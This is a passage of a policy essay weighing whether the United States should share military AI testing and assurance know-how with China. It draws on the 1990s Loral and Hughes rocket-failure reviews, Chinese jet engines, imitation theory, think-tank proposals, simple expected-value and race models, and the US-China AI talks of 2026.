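The PLA also lacks the evidence that Ukraine and Russia get from combat, because it is at peace. It can fly drones in bad weather and jam them on exercise grounds, as Zeng and Zheng recommend, but its own soldiers must play the enemy. Borrowed test methods could partly make up for the lack of combat evidence, so they may be more useful to the PLA than to the Russian army, which can learn by sending another wave of drones. China might also obtain combat data from Russia. Russian developers already build applications on Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, but that is not evidence that Russia shares battlefield data with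 China.

The war in Ukraine is also an imperfect model for a war over Taiwan. Much of the fighting would be over water, at ranges that a $300 drone cannot cover. The PLA would depend more on missiles, aircraft and ships, which are expensive enough that each failure matters. Commanders would have less chance to learn by trial and error, because they might fire a large part of their best missiles in the first days.

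Rivalry could create urgency without a war, as the PLA Daily contributor expected in 2020. American policy since 2025 makes that more likely. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is fielding AI before it finishes testing, they may let the PLA field the same systems with less assurance than they would otherwise require.

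## Has reliability know-how sped up a rival's weapons before?

American engineers gave China reliability know-how in the 1990s, when they helped Chinese engineers work out why a series of rockets had failed. They supplied failure analysis and advice on testing rather than better rockets, so the episode is a close precedent for sharing assurance knowledge with a rival. Chinese jet engines are a contrasting case, because China had designs for years before it could build engines good enough to replace Russian ones.

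### Three lost satellites

Between December 1992 and February 1996, three Chinese Long March rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites, the first two made by Hughes and the third by its competitor Loral. The state-owned China Great Wall Industry Corporation was selling the launches to foreign customers at low prices. A US House select committee later investigated what the two manufacturers had told China and published its findings in the Cox Committee's report (1999).

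Hughes concluded that it lost both satellites because the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during launch, failed. After the 1992 failure, Chinese engineers denied that their rocket was to blame. They strengthened the fairing anyway, but with extra rivets instead of the structural changes Hughes had suggested. The next launch of a Hughes satellite, in August 1994, succeeded, but the one after that, in January 1995, failed in the same way as the 1992 launch.

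Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence expert on Chinese missiles, explains the pattern in a Stanford University critique of the Cox report, *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). The fairing was barely strong enough, and both failures came in winter, when high-altitude winds added to the stress. The August success was therefore weak evidence that a January launch would succeed, just as a drone trial in clear air is weak evidence that the drone will work in fog.

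Hughes went further after the second failure, giving China enough know-how to correct "oversimplified" mathematical models of the forces on a rocket in flight, according to the Pentagon's assessment as summarised in *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers under U.S. Satellite Export Policy* (Kan, 2003).

Loral's satellite was on the first commercial flight of a new rocket, the Long March 3B. The rocket tipped over before clearing the launch tower, then hit a hillside 22 seconds after lift-off. Chinese officials reported six deaths, though other accounts put the number at about 100. Within two weeks China Great Wall blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that measures the rocket's orientation.

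Insurers had paid almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures, and they refused to cover another launch without an independent review. China Great Wall asked a Loral vice president to chair the review. Engineers from Loral, Hughes and European companies, some of them retired, met their Chinese counterparts in California and Beijing in April and May 1996.

The reviewers noticed that a broken wire in the inner frame did not explain all the telemetry, the measurements the rocket had radioed to the ground. They named two other possible locations for the fault, including the unit's "follow-up frame", and recommended testing all three. They also warned that China's tests might subject electronic equipment to less noise and lighter loads than a real flight. They advised stricter quality control and backups for any part whose failure alone could destroy the rocket.

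The Cox Committee reconstructed what happened next from Chinese documents. China Great Wall had rejected the follow-up frame as an explanation during the Beijing meetings. It began testing that explanation around 20 May, ten days after Loral faxed the review's report, and finished within a month. The tests ruled out the broken wire and pointed to bad joints in the follow-up frame's power amplifier. In April 1997 the Chinese engineers listed 44 corrective actions, covering everything the reviewers had recommended. The Long March 3B successfully launched another Loral satellite that August.

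### What the advice was worth

US government agencies disagreed about how much the Loral review had helped China.

| Agency | Judgement |
|---|---|
| CIA, June 1996 | The review disclosed no significant missile know-how |
| Defense Department, August 1996 | It very likely led China to the true fault, with potential for moderate harm to US security |
| State Department, March 1997 | It could significantly improve the reliability and production of the Long March 3B's guidance system |
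| Defense Technology Security Administration, May 1997 | It was likely to make Chinese rockets and ballistic missiles more reliable |
| Interagency team, July 1998 | China may have found the fault sooner, and Western diagnostic methods were the most worrying thing it saw |

The Cox Committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had improved the reliability of Chinese rockets and that their information would also be useful for future missiles. *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999), a Chinese rebuttal, accused the committee of "making a fuss" about the failures. Loral denied that its participation led to any of China's improvements.

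Franklin's criticism is more useful because Franklin concedes part of the case. Franklin thinks some Chinese engineers must already have been unhappy with an explanation that did not fit the telemetry, and were probably doing much the same analysis themselves. But Franklin agrees with the interagency team that the review may have helped the engineers find the fault sooner, and thinks they also learned from it the important lesson that American managers would not accept a finding that left even the slightest discrepancy in the data.

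The timing supports the committee's view that the review mattered. China had rejected the right explanation but tested it soon after receiving the report. Only two of the 44 corrective actions on China's later list clearly matched the list it had presented before the review. However, the later list followed another year of work and would probably have grown without foreign advice. The best-supported conclusion is that the review saved China some time, though nobody can say how much, and perhaps another rocket.

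Kan notes that China reported 27 consecutive successful launches from October 1996 to the end of 2002. A rocket with a 90% success rate would have about a 6% chance of such a run, and one with an 80% success rate about a 0.2% chance. Chinese rockets therefore probably became more reliable, although starting the count just after a string of failures makes the improvement look larger.

The record does not establish why they improved. China made many changes at once, including discarding every remaining amplifier from the faulty batch. It also had strong commercial reasons to do better, since customers were moving to European and Russian rockets. Furniss, writing in *Flight International* soon after the 1996 crash, judged that only one of China's six remaining launch contracts was safe. The run included several types of rocket, some with a different guidance unit from the one the Loral team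 examined. The Long March 2E, whose fairing Hughes had analysed, did not fly again between 1995 and the committee's report, so Hughes's advice could have contributed to the run only through other rockets.

### From rockets to missiles

China's Long March rockets grew out of its ballistic missiles. The Long March 2, 3 and 4 series use a booster that China also produces as the DF-5A, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The CIA compared 11 categories of technology in space rockets and ICBMs and found that six were the same, four were similar and only the warhead was unique to missiles. The two programmes also shared some engineers. The vice-director of a Beijing guidance institute attended both sets of meetings with Loral's team, and the Cox Committee thought that anything significant from the meetings would have reached the missile programme this way.

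Greater reliability would have been useful to China, which had about 20 ICBMs that could reach the United States at the time. If 80% of them would have worked in a war, better engineering that raised this to 90% would have increased the expected number of working missiles from 16 to 18. Without that improvement, China would have needed two or three more missiles to get the same result.

But there is no public evidence that any Chinese missile improved in this way. China's deployed missiles did not use fairings, and the government's experts agreed that anything Hughes taught China would affect reliability rather than range or accuracy. The interagency team thought China was unlikely to use the Long March 3B's guidance system in future ICBMs. The committee judged that China could adapt it for a mobile missile, but acknowledged that engineers would first have to make it more rugged. Missile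 engineers could have used the diagnostic methods more easily than the fairing or the guidance system, but outsiders could not observe whether they did.

Reliability came close to being the binding constraint on China's commercial launches. China had rockets, low prices and foreign customers, but insurers would not cover the launches until someone independent had checked China's explanation for the crash. After the review and the repairs removed that obstacle, others appeared. Kan reports that China had no commercial satellite launches from 2000 to at least October 2003, and that American sanctions over missile sales banned satellite exports to China from September 2001.

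Franklin attributes the missile force's small size, by contrast, to China's limited resources and its choice to rely on a few survivable weapons, not to doubts about whether they would work. More reliable missiles would have made the force somewhat stronger but would not have removed the main limit on its size.

### How failure analysis came to need a licence

Neither company had a State Department licence for what its engineers told China about the rockets, whereas officials had deliberately shared American ideas for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Hughes had cleared its 1995 disclosures with a Commerce Department official, who later admitted that the approval was a mistake. Loral's technology transfer control manager had told the reviewers that they could freely discuss information in the public domain, but the State Department said this was wrong.

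Under American arms export rules, an expert can be providing a "defense service" even if they use only public information. Giving a foreign engineer an encyclopedia article needs no licence, but an experienced engineer who uses the same article to guide a technical discussion about a rocket may need one, because they are also passing on judgement about which facts matter. This distinction fits the Loral case well, since the reviewers' main contribution was to point out what the Chinese explanation had missed.

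In 1998 Congress required companies to get a licence before taking part in any launch-failure investigation. It also moved satellite export licensing from the Commerce Department back to the State Department and made exporters pay for Pentagon monitoring. Franklin warned that the new rules would drive customers to European manufacturers. The rules also affected universities, and Stanford withdrew from an international space project rather than register as a munitions contractor.

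Loral settled with the State Department in 2002 for $20 million, including at least $6 million to improve its own export controls, without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 after the department alleged 123 violations. They expressed regret for not obtaining licences and acknowledged that helping a launch operator could aid missile development. The settlements concern the companies' compliance and don't show whether any Chinese missile became more reliable.

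### Engines that could not be trusted

China began developing the WS-10 fighter jet engine in the 1980s but relied heavily on Russian engines until around 2020, when the WS-10 largely replaced them in new J-10 and J-20 fighters. In 2019, The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* still listed turbofans, the type of engine modern fighters use, among the technologies in which Chinese industry lagged.

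The Diplomat points out that even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that figure applied to each flight, an air force with 100 such fighters, each flying 200 times a year, would have about 20 engine failures a year.

Buying an engine does not teach the buyer how to build one. The National Interest's *The One Enormous Problem Tailing the Chinese Air Force* discusses a Russian claim that nobody can reach the core of one of Russia's advanced engines without breaking it. Even with an intact core, engineers could measure a turbine blade to a fraction of a millimetre without learning how its maker cast it or why the maker rejected other blades that looked the same.

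Better materials, more precise manufacturing, better testing and persistence could all have helped end the delay. China has not published the failure rates and service lives that might show which mattered most. Assurance knowledge would have been less useful if the main obstacle was materials or manufacturing. A test can reveal that a blade cracks after 600 hours, but engineers who cannot make a better alloy or cast the blade more evenly will still have an unreliable engine.

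The Long March 3B's fault, by contrast, was hard to find, but once the engineers found it, they could replace the faulty batch with amplifiers that worked. Failure analysis helps a lagging state most when it can already produce the fix. For the engines, much of the work probably remained after the fault was found.

Extra money also cannot easily shorten engine testing. Running an engine continuously for 1,000 hours takes six weeks, and the test may have to restart from zero if a blade is redesigned. Running ten engines for 100 hours each gives the same total hours, but it will not reveal a crack that appears after 600. Foreign advice on where to look could have saved some of these test cycles, but not all.

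### The know-how that stays behind

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, explain delays of this kind in general by arguing that weapons have become too complex for rivals to copy the best ones quickly and cheaply. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and some 300,000 in the 2010s, all of which have to work together. Going from 300 components to 300,000 raises the number of possible pairs from 44,850 to about 45 billion. The components in most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to work out which ones do.

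An imitator therefore needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled workers and past experience that let it use foreign knowledge. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but it could not make them because its milling machines were not accurate enough.

Much of the remaining knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot write it down. An engineer with 30 years' experience may recognise that one design will be easier to manufacture than another without being able to explain exactly why. Spies can steal drawings, but tacit knowledge spreads best when people work together face to face.

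Gilli and Gilli list testing among the skills that are hard to acquire. A weapons developer needs equipment such as supersonic wind tunnels, pilots with combat experience, and specialists who can interpret a strange result and correct its cause. Experience in civilian industry helps less with this than it did a century ago, when carmakers could switch to building aircraft engines.

Their evidence comes from two attempts at imitation. Germany quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleships before the First World War, whereas China struggled between 1991 and 2018 to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. China should have found copying easy, because it had benefited greatly from globalisation and used cyber espionage more extensively than any other country.

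The comparison is weakened by the fact that the two cases are almost a century apart and differ in much besides weapon complexity. Matching the F-22 is also a demanding standard, since a worse stealth fighter still counts as fielded and can still win battles. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology with most of the PLA's current capabilities, though it agrees that advanced technology is difficult to copy.

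Some difficult technologies have also spread faster than the theory suggests. CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* notes that China made its nuclear submarines quieter in about half the time the United States and the Soviet Union took. It suggests espionage as the likely reason, partly because China tends to be somewhat slower with other advanced technologies. If so, stolen information can sometimes save decades, even in one of the fields that Gilli and Gilli consider hardest.

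The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Gilli and Gilli criticise, had written that copying a specific technology is not difficult. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the argument in the same journal. Horowitz had also warned that closer ties between armed forces and commercial industry could make military technology easier to loot. This warning matters more for AI than for jet engines, because armies can adapt civilian language models but cannot put an airliner's engine in a fighter.

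### What carries over to AI

AI models lack the barrier that stopped the Soviet propeller makers. Anyone who obtains a trained model's files can reproduce it exactly if they have suitable computers to run it. Test software and collections of test images are just as easy to copy. Software also doesn't crack with age, so testers can run a thousand copies at once in a simulator, while an engine tester has to wait for the engine to build up running hours. These differences suggest that assurance knowledge in the form of files would reach a rival much faster than engine know-how did.

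Knowing how to use the files is harder to pass on. Gilli and Gilli observe that nobody can work out how software functions from physical laws, as they might with a wing, and that software must fit the weapon's hardware perfectly. A library of American test images would help the PLA check a recogniser that uses a similar camera. For a different sensor or enemy, the PLA's testers would have to decide which new images to collect, which experienced testers do partly by judgement.

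Frequent updates make findings about individual faults less valuable. Once China had replaced the faulty amplifiers, that fault was gone unless the factory repeated its mistake. But if an AI developer updates a model every week, a report on last month's failures soon goes out of date. The lasting benefit would come from learning how to investigate failures, which was the interagency team's main worry in 1998. Gilli and Gilli would expect this know-how to spread slowly.

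The Loral case suggests that reliability know-how can spread quickly between people who already share most of the skills. Two short sets of meetings and a report of about 200 pages were enough to redirect the Chinese investigation, because the Chinese engineers had the telemetry, laboratories and training to act on the advice. China's civilian AI companies employ many people who know how to evaluate models, so with their help the PLA could probably absorb general advice on testing. The PLA may have fewer people who know how a target recogniser fails under jamming or against decoys, and it might learn much more about these failures from working beside foreign testers than from reading their manuals.

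China also had to be willing to take advice. Hughes had identified the weak fairing by early 1993, but China denied the fault, added rivets and lost another satellite. In 1996 China accepted a review and dropped its own explanation. Franklin credits the insurers, who forced China to be more open by refusing to cover another launch. A PLA test centre has no insurer, so the pressure to be open would have to come from senior officers.

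## What should a leading state share when it does not know the bottleneck?

A government that knows how to test military AI has to decide what to tell its rival before it can be sure what is holding the rival back. Analysts disagree about how much to share, and they seldom say which bottleneck they think the rival faces.

### Brakes for a rival

RAND's 2025 commentary, which compared safety help to "seatbelts and brakes", relies partly on a Cold War case. The United States shared permissive action link (PAL) technology with the Soviet Union. PALs block the use of a nuclear weapon unless the operator enters a secret code. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. American officials were less willing to help Pakistan because they feared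 that better control over launches would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk.

RAND expects that if China's AI systems became more trustworthy, China would probably use them in more of the military roles where failure is dangerous. That could make China a stronger competitor, but it could also put systems that were only slightly safer into places where a fault might start a crisis. The argument assumes that unreliability is restraining China now. If the constraint is something else, making the systems more reliable would not expand their use.

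Some safety techniques also improve the AI itself. Developers train a model using people's ratings of its answers, and RAND points out that this method can teach Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. A test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks could help someone train a model to attack. RAND therefore prefers to discuss non-technical topics, including risk management, incident reporting and the lessons of running a safety institute.

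Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical work by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a rival do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged verification and writing shared protocols less difficult than the other two areas. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. They thought shared infrastructure and evaluations looked harder but did not advise against either.

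Their worry about evaluations mostly concerns particular methods. Two countries could build a test for biased answers together and reveal very little. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are more sensitive, because they can improve the model directly. For example, researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step.

Neither ranking is a good guide to what would speed fielding, because both mainly concern secrets and capabilities. A shared protocol reveals few secrets if both sides already know what is in it. But Chinese military writers complain that they lack test standards, so an agreed standard might free projects that have stalled for lack of one. Advice on running a safety institute contains no algorithms, but an army with good engineers and weak test organisations might value it more than another set of test questions.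 RAND accepts that sharing on some non-technical topics could, like better brakes on a car, let a state go faster.

### The case for exchanging test methods

Bresnick, who recorded the Chinese complaints about testing, nevertheless suggests that the two countries discuss standards for testing military AI. Such talks might improve mutual understanding and restrain an arms race, although Bresnick thinks binding agreements would be difficult to reach. Bresnick does not estimate how many more systems the PLA might field as a result of the talks.

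In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and the two share some of their methods. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, particularly wants them to compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Sheehan admits there is a "fine line" between learning to test for an ability and learning to build it. As a rough guide, if a technique made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

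That guide works better for civilian models than for weapons. A test method could make a targeting system 25% safer and 2% more capable, but also lead the PLA to field 50% more of those systems.

Chinese scholars disagree with one another too. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of separately written essays from Tsinghua University's security centre, Xiao Qian wants joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing. Sun Chenghao favours broad civilian cooperation but would not rush into military technical cooperation, because nuclear and other strategic weapons are so sensitive and China and the United States trust each other so little. Sun would rather build on the two countries' agreement that people must control nuclear weapons.

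Qi (2026), of Peking University, goes further in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, suggesting that the two countries might eventually attempt "limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices". American officials have reason to be wary, since the PLA could benefit. But Sun's caution suggests that not all Chinese experts are eager to obtain American test methods.

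Instead of sharing now or refusing, a leading state can prepare to share later. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a RAND paper of the same title, which starts from the premise that keeping future engagement with China possible serves American interests. Officials could decide now what they would share after a serious accident. The earlier RAND commentary gives a reason to begin talking before an accident. American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact when the United States shared PALs, and the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

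### What the PLA could learn without help

Much of the general advice is already public. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) lists 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts took nearly two years to agree on. They include testing AI in conditions close to those of real use, checking that simulations are valid, examining whole systems as well as their parts, and attacking the data and models as an enemy would. Zeng and Zheng called for some of the same practices in PLA Daily. PLA engineers can read the list, but it does not identify which kinds of jamming will confuse a particular drone.

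Test software is also easy to obtain. Bucknall and colleagues mention two tools for evaluating language models, Inspect, from Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Project Moonshot, from a Singaporean foundation. These programs organise and score tests, but the PLA would still need its own recordings of submarines or images of camouflaged vehicles. Chinese researchers can learn from colleagues abroad as well. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety.

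Hands-on experience is harder to get. As the Long March case suggested, the PLA would probably have to learn it in person from foreign testers.

An independent test body is even harder to copy. The PLA could copy another country's staffing plan and procedures, and that country could explain how it protects its testers from pressure, but neither would make the PLA's own reports honest.

### An expected gain of 17%

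The arithmetic below uses invented probabilities to show how uncertainty about the bottleneck affects the decision. Suppose there is a 30% chance that reliability binds, a 40% chance that command or integration does, and a 30% chance that data or chips do. Suppose also that sharing would raise fielding by 50%, 5% and 0% in these three cases. The expected gain is

0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 0% = 17%

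The result depends heavily on the first probability. The table shows the result for different values of that probability, with the remainder divided between the other two cases in the same proportion as before.

| Chance that reliability binds | Expected gain in PLA fielding |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 70% | 36% |

Each additional ten percentage points of probability adds nearly five points to the gain. Officials who disagree about sharing may therefore agree about its benefits and dangers and differ only over what is holding the PLA back.

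The expected gain of 17% averages a 30% chance of a large jump in fielding and a 70% chance of little or no change, so it is not a forecast that fielding will rise by 17%. An official mainly worried about the worst case should look at the 50% jump instead, though that figure assumes that no other limit lies just above the one that sharing removes.

The PLA would also learn some of this by itself. Suppose it would field 100 systems a year without sharing, so sharing adds an expected 17 a year until the PLA would have learned the same things itself. If that would have taken six months, sharing adds eight or nine systems in total, and if it would have taken three years, sharing adds 51. Sending the PLA a standard it already has adds none.

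RAND partly accepts the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most American technical secrets anyway, but replies that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. This reply is strongest for knowledge that improves the models themselves, because better models may help researchers build the next ones, so an early lead can grow. A way to test vehicle recognition in fog is unlikely to have that effect. Getting it six months early would give the PLA about 25 extra systems if reliability is the bottleneck, and very few if it is not. Those 25 could still matter if a war began soon afterwards.

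### When are fewer accidents worth more systems?

An accident with a Chinese system could harm the United States or its allies, for example if a drone attacked the wrong ship. Better testing should make each system less likely to cause an accident, but it may also put more systems into use. If accidents rise in proportion to the number of systems, 17% more systems would cause more accidents in total unless testing cut the rate per system by at least

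1 − 1/1.17 ≈ 15%

If reliability is the binding constraint and sharing assurance knowledge raises fielding by 50%, the failure rate must fall by a third to keep total failures the same. If something else is the constraint and fielding does not change, any reduction in the failure rate lowers the total. Sharing is therefore safest when reliability is not the binding constraint.

To compare accidents with military power, let A be the harm the United States expects from accidents with one Chinese system, and M the military harm to the United States if China fields one more. If sharing raises fielding by a fraction g and cuts accidents per system by a fraction x, it is worthwhile when

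A × [1 − (1 + g)(1 − x)] > g × M

The left side is the accident harm that sharing avoids for each existing system, and the right side is the harm from facing more systems. The table shows how large A must be relative to M.

| Increase in fielding | Accidents per system fall by 25% | Accidents per system fall by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | A at least 0.24 × M | A at least 0.11 × M |
| 17% | A at least 1.4 × M | A at least 0.41 × M |
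| 50% | Never worthwhile | A at least 2 × M |

The PLA's own learning reduces both the benefit and the harm of sharing a test method. If the PLA would soon have discovered the method on its own, it would also soon have prevented the accidents without help. The likelihood of independent discovery is therefore a reason to think that sharing matters little, but it does not show that sharing is a good idea.

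The ratio of A to M varies greatly between systems. A missile-warning system that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack could contribute to a nuclear war, while a better one would add little to China's striking power. Better software for guiding anti-ship missiles would do the United States great military harm, and many of the errors it prevented would have wasted Chinese missiles. The United States therefore has much more reason to share ways of catching false alarms than ways of recognising ships through jamming. The objection about Pakistan still applies to warning systems, because leaders who trust them more might leave themselves less time to decide.

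The formula omits at least one drawback of sharing. Another RAND paper suggests that as AI incidents become more common, skill at managing AI risk may become a national advantage. If so, a government that teaches this skill to a rival gives up some of its own advantage, even if the rival never fields another weapon.

A leading state can correct some dangerous misunderstandings without sharing test methods. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* reports that before ChatGPT appeared, serious defence officials in Washington and Beijing strongly suspected each other of putting AI in charge of nuclear launches, or close to it. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

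Qi proposes a similarly narrow channel for crises. The two sides would use it to check whether a dangerous AI fault was real, faked, local or spreading, and would leave blame for later. A message might give the time of the fault, the sector affected, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain it, none of which would help the PLA get a drone through its trials.

Information that reveals how strong each side is can have the opposite effect. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled a race to use a dangerous new military technology. In their model, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close drastically reduce safety to win. Public information is still better than private information on balance. But the risk that close rivals will cut safety gives the two governments a reason to begin by sharing how they handle faults,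 and to say less about how well their best systems perform.

### Can a safer technology make a race more dangerous?

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) worked out when the Pakistan objection holds. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully, and both learn more about it over time. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Both states get a payoff of −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them.

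In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is low, at 0.3. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both states wait, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits but the leader uses the weaker version, and both use the most powerful version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version from the start.

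With the model's other numbers, a risk of 18% per use gives about a 9% chance that the race ends in disaster. If researchers reduce the risk per use to 16%, the chance of disaster rises to about 17%, because both states stop holding back. The risk per use would have to fall to about 9% before the race was as safe as it was at 18%.

Safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are more willing to use the dangerous version anyway, so a safer one changes their behaviour less. The United States and China are more hostile to each other than the United States and Britain, which Stafford and colleagues use as an example of low enmity. But the PLA appears to keep most AI away from weapons in peacetime, and a modest safety improvement could tempt a state that is holding back. Sharing might therefore be riskier now than during a war, when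 the PLA would field unreliable systems anyway.

Keeping a rival behind has its own risks. In the model, when enmity is high, a fairly capable laggard cuts corners in the hope of winning, and the risk of disaster falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in people, where participants who fell behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A simulated race is weak evidence of how military leaders would behave, but it suggests that refusing all help would not necessarily make China more careful.

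A leader might also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager compare it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. The bargain can hold even without perfect monitoring, because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. But when the prize is large, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow.

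In military AI, the United States might share ways of testing warning systems if China agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Sheehan opposes a different bargain, in which China would promise more safety work in return for American chips. A government is unlikely to do safety work well if it does it only as a concession.

### What to share first

A leading state can rank what it might share without knowing the bottleneck. The table does this by comparing how much each option might help the PLA field weapons with how much it would protect everyone else. These judgements are inferences from the arguments above.

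| Knowledge | Likely effect on PLA fielding | Likely benefit to the sharer | Sensible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices about accidents and faults | Almost none | Fewer misread accidents | Share now |
| General test principles | Small, since most are public | Some mutual understanding | Share now |
| Ways to catch false alarms in warning systems | Uncertain | Possibly very large | Share selectively, perhaps for restraint in return |
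| Lessons from running an independent test body | Possibly large if reliability binds | Large only if reports are honest | Start with civilian AI |
| Hands-on help with targeting under jamming | Large if reliability binds | Small | Withhold |

Starting with civilian AI reduces the danger but does not remove it, because Chinese companies and universities also work for the PLA. The fourth row is the hardest to judge, because an honest test body could speed up the fielding of good systems and block bad ones, and nobody outside China knows how many of each the PLA has.

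### The talks in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments were discussing AI by late 2026, but their public plans gave little attention to testing weapons. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, by Hass and Chan, reports that before the Beijing summit in May, Treasury officials said the presidents would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors". At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

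On 8 September, Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development, arguing that China would not pause. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the administration to discuss the pace of development anyway. It proposed an emergency line for urgent safety concerns and a working group in which each side would explain how it uses testing.

Such a group would need officials who understand testing and have the authority to act on what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, the leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process". The problem is worse in the United States, where many of the senior officials who would run the talks change with each administration.
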